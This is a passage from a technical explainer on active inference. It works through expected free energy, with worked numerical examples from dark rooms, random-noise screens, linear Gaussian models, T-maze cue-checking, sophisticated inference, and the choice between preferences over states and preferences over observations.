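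So lowering ambiguity is only sometimes the reason the agent switches on the light. If the agent always sees black in the dark, ambiguity is zero with the light on or off, and the light's whole advantage is lower risk, so an agent that minimised ambiguity alone would have no reason to use the switch.

The light has an advantage over darkness only for the first look. Once the agent knows that the room contains scene 1 and that the scene won't change, it is certain what the light will show, so the light scores 1.099, the same as darkness.

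Preferences can also outweigh information gain. Let b be the agent's preference for black, with the rest shared equally between the scenes. If darkness is always black, the expected free energy is −ln b for staying in the dark and −ln(1 − b) for switching on the light, so the agent stays in the dark if b is above one half. With unequal preferences, the description of darkness does affect the expected free energy. At b = 0.6, staying in the dark has an expected free energy of 0.51 if darkness is black and 1.61 if it is random scenes, because the agent prefers black to either scene.

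### Replies to the dark-room objection

Critics have long objected to the free energy principle with the example of a dark room. If living things minimise surprise, they should find a dark, unchanging place and stay there, but most animals do not.

Active inference researchers have given two main replies, which correspond to the two terms of the rewritten cost. The first concerns preferences. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist answers that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. A creature that expects a rich and changing environment finds an empty dark room very surprising, while a cave-dwelling animal does not. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives a similar answer in terms of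 expected free energy and prior preferences, using a bat as its example of an animal that might be content in the dark. In the calculation above, this amounts to a low value of b. The theorist in the dialogue objects that if a creature's model may contain any expectations at all, the claim that it minimises surprise is true by definition.

The other reply appeals to information gain. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection in 2020, aiming it at predictive processing, the view that the brain mainly works to minimise the error in its predictions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues responded in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent has to minimise free energy over the long run, and should therefore minimise expected free energy. This rewards observations that would change the agent's beliefs, even if leaving the room raises its prediction error for a while. The example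 with flat preferences supports this reply, since the agent gives up a perfectly predictable observation for an uncertain one.

A separate reply, *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), returns to preferences. It argues that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and then act to make them come true.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), reject both answers. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat keep the body in perfect balance, and doubt that anyone would stay there. If defenders of the theory reply that people also optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes, they bring back the desires that the theory set out to replace with predictions. Sun and Firestone also complain that defenders who appeal to the long run never specify how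 long it is. And people replay favourite songs and reread favourite poems, which teach them almost nothing new.

Information gain cannot explain the appeal of the favourite song, for the same reason that the light loses its appeal after one look. The song's appeal must come from the preference distribution, and G does not explain why that distribution is as it is. This is a serious objection to a theory meant to explain human motivation from a single principle. It matters much less to an engineer who writes the preferences down, because once the preferences and the generative model are fixed, G determines whether the agent leaves the room.

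### A screen of random noise

A screen of random static can reveal the opposite failing, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching noise. Some artificial agents receive a bonus reward whenever an observation differs from what they predicted. This works well while prediction errors are a sign that there is something to learn, but static never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus by watching it.

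Suppose a screen has 100 pixels, each black or white at random in every frame. There are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely patterns, so the average surprise of a frame is 100 ln 2 = 69.3 nats, however many frames the agent has seen. A second screen shows one of two still pictures, each equally likely. Its average surprise is 0.69 nats the first time the agent looks and zero after that. An agent that sought surprise would always choose the first screen.

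An agent that minimises G compares the screens differently. With flat preferences over all the patterns, the costs are:

| | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | 0 | 69.31 | 69.31 |
| One of two still pictures | 68.62 | 0 | 68.62 |

Risk alone would favour the static by far, because it matches the flat preferences perfectly. But knowing every hidden fact about the world would not help the agent predict the next frame of static, so the ambiguity equals the entropy of the predicted patterns and the information gain is zero. The still picture scores better overall by 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by learning which picture it is.

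Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, make a similar comparison with an agent in an arena where wind disturbs its sensor. An agent that seeks high entropy goes where the wind is strongest, while one that seeks information gain prefers calm areas, because measuring in the wind is unlikely to reduce its uncertainty.

### Models that leave nothing to explore

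Koudahl and colleagues also show that minimising G gives an agent no reason to explore in linear Gaussian models, which are among the most common in engineering. In one such model, a vehicle moves along a straight track, and its hidden state is its position. An action pushes it a chosen distance, small random disturbances also shift it, and a sensor reports its position with some error. The disturbances and errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the sensor is equally accurate everywhere. Engineers use the Kalman filter to track the hidden state in these models.

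The entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on its variance and not on its mean. If the sensor error has variance R, the ambiguity is ½ ln(2πeR) wherever the vehicle goes. The information gain is

½ ln(1 + V/R),

where V is the variance of the agent's prediction of its position. A push moves the predicted position but leaves V unchanged, so all pushes gain the same information. Only risk differs between plans, and the agent simply steers towards its preferred observations, a method known as KL control.

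Corva (2026) works through a small case in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. The agent's present uncertainty and the disturbance each have variance 1, so V is 2. R is 1. The information gain is ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats, whether the agent stays at position 0 or moves to position 2.

The result for information gain is less general than the result for ambiguity. Less precise pushes raise V, and therefore the information gain, but leave ambiguity unchanged. Koudahl and colleagues confirmed this with pushes of different lengths and variances, and found that only the variance made a difference. The gain also varies if an action multiplies the position instead of adding to it. In Corva's example, multiplying the position by 10 would raise V from 2 to 101 and the information gain from 0.55 to 2.31 nats. Yet the agent would end up less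 sure of its position, with a variance of 0.99 after the observation instead of 0.67. Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs, so an action can increase it by adding uncertainty that the observation then reduces.

Koudahl and colleagues conclude that agents minimising the full G in linear Gaussian models do not explore "under any circumstances". This is right for pushes of equal precision but too strong for actions that multiply the position. They argue that the entropy of the predicted observations cancels when information gain is added to pragmatic value, leaving only a constant ambiguity, but that entropy is still present inside risk. If the agent weakly prefers observations near zero, with a variance of 10,000, and its predicted position is zero, then multiplying the position by 10 has a G about 1.76 nats lower than leaving it alone. Almost all of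 that difference is information gain.

Exploration returns in a more useful form when the sensor is more accurate in some places than in others. Corva lets the error variance grow with distance from zero, as R = 1 + x², and evaluates it at the predicted position x. Staying at 0 still gains 0.55 nats of information, but moving to 2 raises R to 5 and cuts the gain to 0.17. This gives the agent a reason to go where it can see well, like someone who walks up to a sign to read it. The two positions differ by 0.80 nats in ambiguity but only 0.38 in information gain, because the readings at position 2 are also more spread out, and risk includes a credit for that spread.

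Control engineers described the same division decades ago. They use the term "dual effect" for an action's influence on how well the controller knows the state, as distinct from its influence on the state itself. Corva argues that the missing drive to explore in linear Gaussian active inference is the same thing as the missing dual effect.

### Novelty

Some versions of G also give credit for novelty, the information that the agent expects to gain about the parameters of its model. Writing θ for these parameters,

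novelty = Σ q(o, s|plan) KL[q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of observations and states. Novelty has the same form as information gain, with beliefs about parameters in place of beliefs about states, and the agent subtracts it from the cost:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

*Planning and navigation as active inference* writes expected free energy in its other form, as the negative sum of novelty, salience and extrinsic value. Salience is the information gain about hidden states, and extrinsic value is the pragmatic value.

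The owner from the first section is unsure whether sour milk smells fine four times in ten or two times in ten. If the two are equally likely, the average chance is 0.3, so the ambiguity of sniffing milk known to be sour is the entropy of a 30–70 outcome, 0.611 nats. If the owner knew which probability was right, the entropy would be 0.673 in one case and 0.500 in the other, an average of 0.587. The difference, 0.024 nats, is the novelty of a sniff. Subtracting the novelty from the ambiguity leaves the unpredictability that would remain even if the owner knew the probabilities exactly.

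Novelty is small here because a single sniff gives little information about a frequency, and it shrinks as the agent learns. A second sniff would provide 0.023 nats of novelty on average. This shrinkage also limits the appeal of static to an agent that has not yet learned that static is random. Watching static provides some novelty at first and less with each frame, while a bonus for prediction error would continue indefinitely.

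The terms "risk" and "ambiguity" can be confusing. A referee of *The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making* objected to the researchers calling two kinds of information gain the value of reducing risk and the value of reducing ambiguity. The referee asked them to use "salience" and "novelty" instead, because risk and ambiguity come from a different way of dividing up G.

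Many programs remove novelty by accident when they simplify learning by treating beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* points out that an imagined observation then cannot change the beliefs about parameters, so novelty is exactly zero. The paper describes a planner that keeps these beliefs connected, and tests it on two grid worlds where an agent can find the safe route only by learning how its sensors and movements work. That planner reached the goal in every episode, while planners with the same learning rule but no credit for novelty either stopped learning too early or took the risky route.

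## Why does the agent check a cue before it acts?

In the dark room, the agent gained nothing from the light except knowledge of the scene. More often, people look first because what they see changes what they do next. Active inference researchers usually study this behaviour in the T-maze, where one piece of information raises the agent's chance of a reward from 50% to nearly certain.

### The maze

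A mouse starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the other arm gives a shock. A cue in the lower arm shows where the cheese is. The mouse has two moves, and once it enters the left or right arm it cannot leave. It can gamble on an arm immediately, or use its first move to read the cue and its second to collect the cheese.

Karl Friston and colleagues simulated this task in 2015, and later papers reuse their design. The model has eight hidden states, because the mouse can be in four places and the cheese in two. The mouse knows where it is and how the maze works, but not where the cheese is, and nothing it sees at the junction helps. Its preferences for cheese and against shocks apply after both moves. In this setting, an agent that minimises expected free energy seeks information until there is none left to gain, then goes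 for the reward.

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) used this design to compare three agents. One minimised G, one maximised information gain alone, and one maximised expected utility, which is the pragmatic value without the information gain. The correct arm gave the reward 98% of the time. The log preferences were +6 for the correct arm, −6 for the wrong one and 0 for everything else. Each agent ran 50 trials, and the researchers moved the cheese to the other arm a few times. The agents could not carry anything over between trials, so each trial began with even odds.

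The agent that minimised G read the cue and then went to the cheese in every trial. The agent that maximised information gain also went to the cue, but then it stayed there or returned to the junction, because it had nothing more to learn. The agent that maximised expected utility was equally likely to wait at the junction or visit the cue. It used what it saw if it visited the cue, but if it waited, it often had to guess on its second move, and in the first trial it guessed wrong.

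The tie between waiting and visiting the cue follows from the arithmetic. With even odds of +6 and −6, a blind guess is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Entering an arm at once should therefore have tied too, yet the agent never did that. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the agent's uncertainty about the cheese, but expected utility alone gives uncertainty no weight.

### Two moves planned in advance

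To see how large the advantage of the cue is, suppose that the log preferences are +2 for a reward, −2 for a loss and 0 for anything else, and that the correct arm still pays 98% of the time. The mouse can make five observations: the junction, a cue pointing left, a cue pointing right, a reward and a loss. Exponentiating the log preferences and dividing by their sum gives a preference distribution of 0.702 for a reward, 0.013 for a loss and 0.095 for each of the others. The costs of a single move are:

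| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the junction | 2.354 | 0 | 2.354 |
| Visit the cue | 1.661 | 0 | 1.661 |
| Enter the left or right arm | 1.661 | 0.098 | 1.759 |

The cue and the arms have the same risk, because in both cases the mouse predicts two outcomes at even odds, with log preferences that average 0. The arms have a higher expected free energy only because they are ambiguous. Even if the mouse knew where the cheese was, the odds of finding it in a given arm would be 98–2 or 2–98, which leaves an entropy of 0.098 nats.

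*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes a version of the maze in which the cue and the arms are both less ambiguous than staying put. This is true if the modeller makes the observation at the junction random. As in the dark room, this randomness only shifts the penalty for waiting from risk to ambiguity, and the ranking of the moves stays the same.

Now let the mouse score plans of two moves, with both moves fixed in advance. The costs of the two steps add up as follows, with sums rounded after adding:

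| Fixed plan | G |
|---|---|
| Visit the cue and stay there | 3.321 |
| Visit the cue, then enter the left arm (or the right) | 3.419 |
| Enter an arm at once and remain in it | 3.517 |
| Wait, then visit the cue | 4.014 |

Visiting the cue before entering an arm scores only 0.098 nats better than entering the arm at once, and this difference is exactly the ambiguity of the arm. At a choice precision of 1, the odds are about 1.1 to 1 in favor of visiting the cue first.

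The margin is small because the arm in a fixed plan is chosen before the mouse has seen the cue, so the arm looks equally risky whether or not the mouse reads the cue first.

Scoring fixed plans also counts some information twice. The cheese is equally likely to be in either of two places, so the mouse can gain at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about its location over the whole trial. But a plan to stay at the cue gets credit for 0.693 nats at each step, as if the mouse forgot the answer in between. This happens because the calculation simplifies by treating beliefs about different steps as independent, and it gives staying at the cue the lowest score in the table.

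*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) reports the same pattern. The researchers computed G for all sixteen two-move plans, and in every setting they tried, the best plan was to visit the cue and stay there. Their agent still reached the reward in most settings because it replanned after its first move. In the example above, once the mouse has seen the cue point left, G is lower for the left arm (0.434 nats) than for staying where it is (2.354 nats), so the mouse goes left.

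The simulations also show where this way of scoring goes wrong. When the payoff is almost certain, the ambiguity of the arm disappears, and entering an arm immediately scores the same as visiting the cue first. Some agents then entered the wrong arm on the first move and could not get out. When both arms paid off half the time, the cue was useless, but the agent still visited it.

### Letting the second move depend on the cue

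A contingent plan removes the disadvantage. The mouse visits the cue and then enters the arm the cue indicates. Whichever way the cue points, the mouse expects a reward with probability 0.98 on its second move. That move has a risk of 0.336 and an ambiguity of 0.098, so its expected free energy is 0.434.

If the mouse enters an arm immediately, it has no choice to make later. If it finds a reward, it expects another with probability 0.961, and the second step scores 0.443, where lower is better. If it finds a loss, it expects another loss, and the second step scores 4.130. The average of the two scores is 2.286.

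| Contingent plan | First step | Second step | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | 1.661 | 0.434 | 2.094 |
| Enter an arm at once and remain in it | 1.759 | 2.286 | 4.045 |

Checking the cue now scores 1.95 nats better than gambling, which gives odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the cue at a choice precision of 1. Almost all of the difference comes from reward. A mouse that has read the cue expects a second move worth 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 2 = 1.92, while a mouse that gambles expects 0. Information gain contributes only the other 0.03, because the mouse learns almost everything about where the cheese is under either plan.

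So a mouse that counted only reward would also visit the cue if it could foresee using what it learned. Sajid and colleagues' agent that maximised expected utility was indifferent because it scored fixed plans. Information gain matters more to an agent that can't look ahead like this, because it gives the agent a reason to visit the cue before working out what the cue is for.

An agent that plans contingently can still seek useless information. If both arms gave a reward half the time, checking the cue would score 0.693 nats better than choosing an arm, even though knowing the "correct" arm would not help the agent get a reward.

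### Sophisticated inference in the maze

Sophisticated inference, the method that Friston and colleagues introduced to build this foresight into G, defines the cost of an action a by a recursion:

G(a) = risk + ambiguity + Σₒ q(o|a) Σₐ′ P(a′|o) G(a′|o).

Here a′ is an action the agent might take after observing o, and its score depends on the beliefs the agent would hold by then. An ordinary agent considers what would happen if it took an action, while a sophisticated agent also considers what it would then believe.

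The figure of 1.95 nats applies if the mouse is certain to take the best second move. If it instead expects to choose with a precision of 1, it gives itself only a 76% chance of following the cue, and the cue's advantage shrinks to 1.46 nats.

Friston and colleagues compared agents with different horizons in a T-maze whose cue was right 95% of the time. The costs were −2 for a reward and +2 for a punishment. Each agent had 32 trials. After the first couple, the reward was always on the left, so an agent that learned from trial to trial could eventually skip the cue.

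The agent that looked two moves ahead confidently visited the cue, then switched to going straight to the left arm at trial 16. The agent that looked one move ahead also preferred the cue but was partly inclined to stay at the junction, and it switched at trial 10. An agent that considered only expected cost was indifferent between the cue and the junction, and in some trials it never entered either arm.

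Judged by when it switched, the less sophisticated agent looks better. The researchers then made the cue slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The agent looking two moves ahead still visited it, and switched at trial 12. The agent looking one move ahead stayed at the junction throughout, so it avoided every punishment but never found the reward. This is the paper's clearest evidence for looking ahead, since an immediate credit for information can't outweigh a larger immediate penalty.

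Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. In a second task, the rat had five actions and 64 possible positions, which gives about 10 billion paths for a horizon of four moves and about 10¹⁵ for six. To keep the search small, the program drops any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below 1/16. Friston and colleagues report that it usually examined several hundred paths, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. The search stays this small only if the agent has fairly definite beliefs. It also ignores what the agent would do after a rare observation, even if the best response to that observation would be very different.

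In the second task, the rat's goal was to reach the centre of a grid in which some squares gave mild shocks. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares close to the goal, because every way around the barrier began by moving away from the goal. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path. When the rat had to discover the shock squares and received credit for novelty, it learned enough in four visits to take the shortest path on the fifth.

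### Contingent plans without a search tree

Two papers from 2026 obtain contingent plans from ordinary inference instead of a tree search. The first step, by Nuijten and colleagues, is to multiply the generative model by a preference distribution over states and by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors:

- Each plan gets a factor proportional to exp(H[q(s|plan)]), which favours plans that could lead to many different states.
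- Each state gets a factor proportional to exp(−H[P(o|s)]), which favours states with predictable observations.
- Each pair of a state and an observation gets a factor that grows with the information it gives about the model's parameters.

Variational free energy contains the average negative logarithm of each factor. The factor for plans adds −H[q(s|plan)], which combines with the preferences to give the risk over states. The factor for states adds the ambiguity, and the factor for pairs subtracts the novelty. So minimising variational free energy in the enlarged model minimises the average G of the plans, plus a complexity term for beliefs that depart from what the original model predicts.

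This alone doesn't make the plans contingent. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* shows that if the agent must treat its future actions as independent of future states, it can represent only fixed plans. If its beliefs cover states and actions jointly, it can divide the joint probability of a state and an action by the probability of the state. This gives the probability of each action in each state, which is a contingent plan.

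The T-maze cannot clearly separate fixed-plan agents from sophisticated ones. Nuijten and colleagues ran 200 episodes of a version in which the agent moved one place at a time. A fixed-plan agent, a sophisticated agent and their own agent all visited the cue and found the reward in every episode. Two agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes. After reading the cue, an agent can finish the task with a fixed plan, so replanning makes up for the fixed-plan agent's lack of foresight.

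Both papers therefore use a harder test, the Reactivity Maze. Five places form a ring, and one of two of them is the goal. A cue shows which, but leaving the cue drops the agent at a random place on the ring, so the right next move depends on where it lands. Reaching the correct goal pays 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can also turn down a knob that controls how reliably it moves and settle for a safe exit that pays 0.33. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* reports these results for 100 episodes:

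| Agent | Credit for information | Later actions can depend on later states | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed inference only | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors, independent actions | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| G of fixed plans | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Epistemic priors, joint beliefs | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |

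Only the agents with both ingredients did well, which supports the claim that foresight does not require a tree search. The size of the gap is less certain, because in the earlier paper, on almost the same maze, fixed plans scored by G reached the correct goal in 61% of episodes instead of 12%. It is also surprising that an agent read the cue every time but succeeded only once in 100 episodes, since it could replan after leaving the cue and needed only one well-chosen move.

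The first row also does not show that an agent must value information to visit the cue. That agent's plan lets later actions depend on which place is the goal, whether or not it has seen the cue, so it expects to gain nothing by visiting the cue. The papers do not test an agent that maximises reward while basing its planned actions only on what it will have learned by then.

### Three tests by Kouw

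Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, ran three tests in which checking first takes increasing effort. The paper mainly derives G in a new way, by requiring the agent to gain a minimum amount of information, which sets the weight on information. Kouw compares an agent built this way, here called the constrained agent, with one that minimises G in the standard way. Both replan at every step.

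A third planner, Q-MDP, gives information no value. It calculates how good each action would be if the hidden state were known, then averages over its beliefs about that state. This amounts to assuming that its uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whichever action it takes. Kouw gave it a longer horizon than the constrained agent in the two harder tests, so a short horizon could not explain a poor result.

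The first test was a T-maze with a 98% payoff, three steps per trial and 200 trials for each agent. The agent that minimised G and the constrained agent both visited the cue and reached the reward in every trial. Q-MDP reached the reward in 82% of trials. It visited the cue in 79% of them, but only because waiting carried little penalty, and in the remaining 18% it guessed the wrong arm. When Kouw gave the constrained agent the same preferences as the standard one and fixed its weight on information at 1, their choice probabilities were identical up to rounding error.

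In the second test, the cue was at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps from two possible goals. The agents planned six steps ahead and had up to 25 steps per trial.

| Agent in the cue grid | Visited the cue | Reached the rewarding goal |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained agent | 100% | 84% |
| Minimises G | 0% | 45% |
| Minimises G, with loss-averse preferences | 100% | 99.5% |
| Q-MDP | 1% | 36.5% |

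Here the standard agent that minimises G never checked the cue and did no better than chance. This happened because its preferences gave probability 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing happening, which made a loss no worse than a delay and either one 6.9 nats worse than a reward. Each step the agent expects to spend at a randomly chosen goal is about 3.5 nats better than a delay on average, while the cue offers at most 0.69 nats of information at any step.

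The same thing happens in the two-move example above. If a loss has a log preference of 0 instead of −2, the fixed plan of entering an arm at once scores 0.90 nats better than the fixed plan of visiting the cue and then entering an arm. With contingent plans, the two options score within 0.01 nats of each other.

When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the agent that minimised G visited the cue in every trial and missed the rewarding goal only once in 200. It did better than the constrained agent, which lost trials because it stayed in the corridor after reading the cue, where no six-step plan reached a goal. Minimising G does not by itself guarantee that an agent will check before it acts. The designer also has to choose preferences that make a wrong guess worse than a delay.

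The third test made the agent choose between two kinds of information. At a junction, one direction led to a cue that showed which of two goals gave a reward in that trial, which was information about a hidden state. The other led to a gate whose destination the agent did not know, which offered novelty. The branches were one-way and three steps long, so the agent could explore only one per trial. What it learned about the gate carried over to later trials, but the rewarding goal changed at random.

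For the first 29 trials, the constrained agent tried the gate every time and had to guess the goal, getting it right 34% of the time. The novelty shrank as the agent learned how the gate worked. From trial 30 on, it went to the cue every time and always reached the right goal, succeeding in 90.5% of trials overall. An agent that minimised G with a novelty term last tried the gate in trial 15 and succeeded in 95.5% of trials. Q-MDP succeeded in 49%.

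Tests with two other agents confirmed that novelty caused the early visits to the gate. One agent already knew where the gate led, so it went straight to the cue from the first trial and was always right. After each trial, the other forgot what it had learned, and it kept trying the gate indefinitely. In this task, the agents missed rewards in the early trials because they were curious about the gate, and what they learned there did not help them find the right goal later.

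## Should the agent's preferences be about states or about observations?

The owner of the milk has so far wanted it to smell fine, but most people would rather it were fresh. The two wishes can lead to different choices. Suppose the owner has a third option besides the fridge and the counter, which is to leave the carton on the counter and stir in vanilla. The milk then smells fine 95% of the time, whether or not it has turned sour. One owner gives probability 0.95 to a fine smell, as before, and another gives probability 0.95 to fresh milk:

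| Plan | Ambiguity | Risk over smells | G if the owner wants a fine smell | Risk over freshness | G if the owner wants fresh milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Counter | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 2.07 |
| Counter with vanilla | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

The first owner uses the vanilla and the second uses the fridge. The vanilla even lowers the ambiguity, because its smell is easy to predict, although the owner learns nothing about the milk from it.

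The two owners' scores differ only in the risk, which compares q(o|plan) with C(o) for the first owner and q(s|plan) with C(s) for the second. Researchers still use both versions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) puts the preferences on future states, while Kouw attaches a goal to every predicted observation. Da Costa and colleagues give formulas for both, and say that SPM, a neuroscience software package that many researchers use for these simulations, computed risk over observations when they wrote.

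### The state version is never smaller

To compare the two versions, one has to connect the two preference distributions. The usual way is to assume that the agent wants each state to produce observations exactly as its model says it does. The preferred probability of a state and an observation together is then C(s) P(o|s), and adding this up over the states gives the preferred observations:

C(o) = Σₛ C(s) P(o|s).

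The predicted probability of the same pair is q(s|plan) P(o|s). Write D for the divergence of the predicted pairs from the preferred ones:

D = Σ q(o, s|plan) ln [q(o, s|plan)/C(o, s)].

We can split D in two ways. If we treat each pair as a state followed by its observation, the factor P(o|s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so D equals the risk over states.

If each pair is instead an observation followed by what it implies about the state, the logarithm splits into two parts, and

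D = KL[q(o|plan) ‖ C(o)] + Σₒ q(o|plan) KL[q(s|o, plan) ‖ C(s|o)].

The first part is the risk over observations. In the second part, q(s|o, plan) is what the agent would believe after the observation, and C(s|o) is what it would believe if it had started from its preferences instead of its predictions. Setting the two expressions for D equal gives

risk over states = risk over observations + average divergence between those two beliefs.

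A divergence is never negative, so the risk over states is never smaller than the risk over observations. The ambiguity is the same in both cases, so G is also never smaller when the preferences are about states than when they are about observations.

This rule doesn't apply to the table, because the two owners chose their preferences separately. That is why the fridge's risk is higher over smells (0.07) than over freshness (0.02). By the formula for C(o), an owner who prefers fresh milk with probability 0.95 should prefer a fine smell with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875. With that preference, the risk over smells is 0.003 for the fridge and 0.32 for the counter, below the risks over freshness of 0.02 and 1.50.

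### How far apart the two versions can be

Da Costa and colleagues replace one risk with the other by assuming that the extra divergence is close to zero. This approximation is good when observations nearly determine the state, because both beliefs then put nearly all their probability on the same state, but it can be poor otherwise.

Take two states, each of which gives its own observation 60% of the time and the other state's observation 40% of the time. The agent prefers the states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so it prefers the observations with probabilities 0.58 and 0.42. A plan that leads to the two states with even odds also leads to the two observations with even odds. Its risk over states is

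0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats,

and its risk over observations is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.58) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.42) = 0.013 nats.

The extra divergence makes up the other 0.498 nats. When risk is measured over observations, the plan scores almost as well as one that reaches the preferred states exactly, and it would come out ahead if its ambiguity were 0.02 nats lower. Its ambiguity would have to be more than 0.511 nats lower if risk were measured over states.

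Such a reversal is easy to produce. Suppose the second, unwanted state is easier to recognise and gives its own observation 80% of the time. The preferred observations become 0.56 and 0.44, and the costs are:

| Plan leads to states | Ambiguity | Risk over states | G with state risk | Risk over observations | G with observation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
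| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.587 | 0.511 | 1.098 | 0.052 | 0.638 |

An agent that uses risk over observations now slightly favours the plan that gives it only an even chance of the state it wants. Minimising the state version need not minimise the observation version, although Champion and colleagues argue that it will because the first is an upper limit on the second. In the table, the first plan has the lower cost over states, but the second has the lower cost over observations. Champion and colleagues also leave open whether the two versions produce different behaviour, and in this example the versions do.

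Having no preferences means different things in the two versions. In the dark room where darkness always looks black, an agent with equal preferences for black, scene 1 and scene 2 switched on the light. That room has four hidden states, because either scene can be there with the light on or off. If the agent instead has equal preferences for the four states, its risk is ln 2 and its ambiguity is zero whatever it does, so it has no reason to touch the switch. Two of the four states look black, so equal preferences for the states give black a preferred probability of one half.

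### Preferences that no state preferences can produce

The formula for C(o) always turns preferred states into preferred observations, but the reverse may be impossible. Champion and colleagues, whose analysis appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in February 2026, show this with the 60% example. Suppose a designer wants the agent to prefer the observations with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If x is the preference for the first state, then

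0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8,

and x = 2. The second state would need a preference of −1. The pair (2, −1) adds up to one, but neither number is a probability. Rescaling cannot help, because the equation has only one solution.

An agent certain to be in the first state would see the first observation 60% of the time, and one certain to be in the second state would see it 40% of the time. Any mixture of the two states gives a probability between those values, so the preference for the first observation has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The owner who prefers a fine smell with probability 0.95 has the same problem, because even fresh milk smells fine only 90% of the time. A preference of 0.95 would require preferring fresh milk with probability 1.1 and sour milk with probability −0.1.

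In general, preferences over states can produce only those observation preferences that are mixtures of the rows of the observation table. With two states and three observations, these mixtures form a line segment within the triangle of all possible observation preferences. With more states than observations, different state preferences can produce the same observation preferences, so knowing which smells an agent prefers would not be enough to determine which states it prefers. A designer can choose any observation preferences only if each state always produces an observation of its own. The two versions of risk are then equal, but ambiguity, the second term of G, is zero.

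This result does not affect a program that uses only one kind of preference. A program with observation preferences predicts the observations, compares them with C(o) and adds the ambiguity, so it doesn't need C(s). In the 60% example with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, its risk cannot fall below 0.105 nats because no plan can produce the first observation often enough, but it can still rank the plans. Champion and colleagues also say that using one kind of preference is not a problem, and that the difficulty arises in programs that combine both kinds and in proofs that move from one formula to another.

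Their table compares four ways of writing G. Three are familiar: risk over states plus ambiguity, risk over observations plus ambiguity, and information gain with pragmatic value. The fourth is

G = −H[q(s|plan)] − Σ q(o, s|plan) ln C(o, s),

which rewards plans that could lead to many different states and penalises pairs of states and observations that the agent does not prefer. It always equals risk over states plus ambiguity. The table shows which formulas one can derive from each definition:

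| Definition of G | Risk over states + ambiguity | Fourth formula | Risk over observations + ambiguity | Information gain and pragmatic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With risk over states | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| With risk over observations | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes | Yes |

The observation version therefore recovers all four, though two of them only as upper limits. To do this, it has to restrict the preferences. The state version accepts any preferences but loses the exact link with information gain. Champion and colleagues add that only the state version has been derived from a more basic assumption.

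The restriction comes from assuming that the preferred pairs use the agent's own link from states to observations. Corva instead multiplies the preference for each observation by the agent's predicted belief about states after that observation, so the preferred pairs are C(o) q(s|o, plan). The extra divergence is then zero by construction, and any observation preferences are allowed, but the implied state preferences depend on the plan. With observation preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the 60% example, the implied preference for the first state is 0.56 under a plan that gives the two states even odds, and 0.92 under one that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Corva calls the choice a convention and points out that it leaves the information gain unchanged.

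If a theorist makes both assumptions at once, the agent can want only what it already expects. Champion and colleagues prove that if preferences change neither the link from states to observations nor the agent's beliefs after an observation, its preferences over states must equal its prior beliefs about them.

### Where the preferences come from

Observation preferences are usually easier for a designer to work with. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of active inference with neural networks, points out that the designer needs only snapshots of the environment in the desired condition. Da Costa and colleagues recommend observation preferences when the generative model is unknown or when the agent is still adding states to it, since the designer cannot list preferred states before they exist. But matching a predicted camera image to a preferred one is hard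 because an image has thousands of pixels, so according to the review few artificial agents have used this method.

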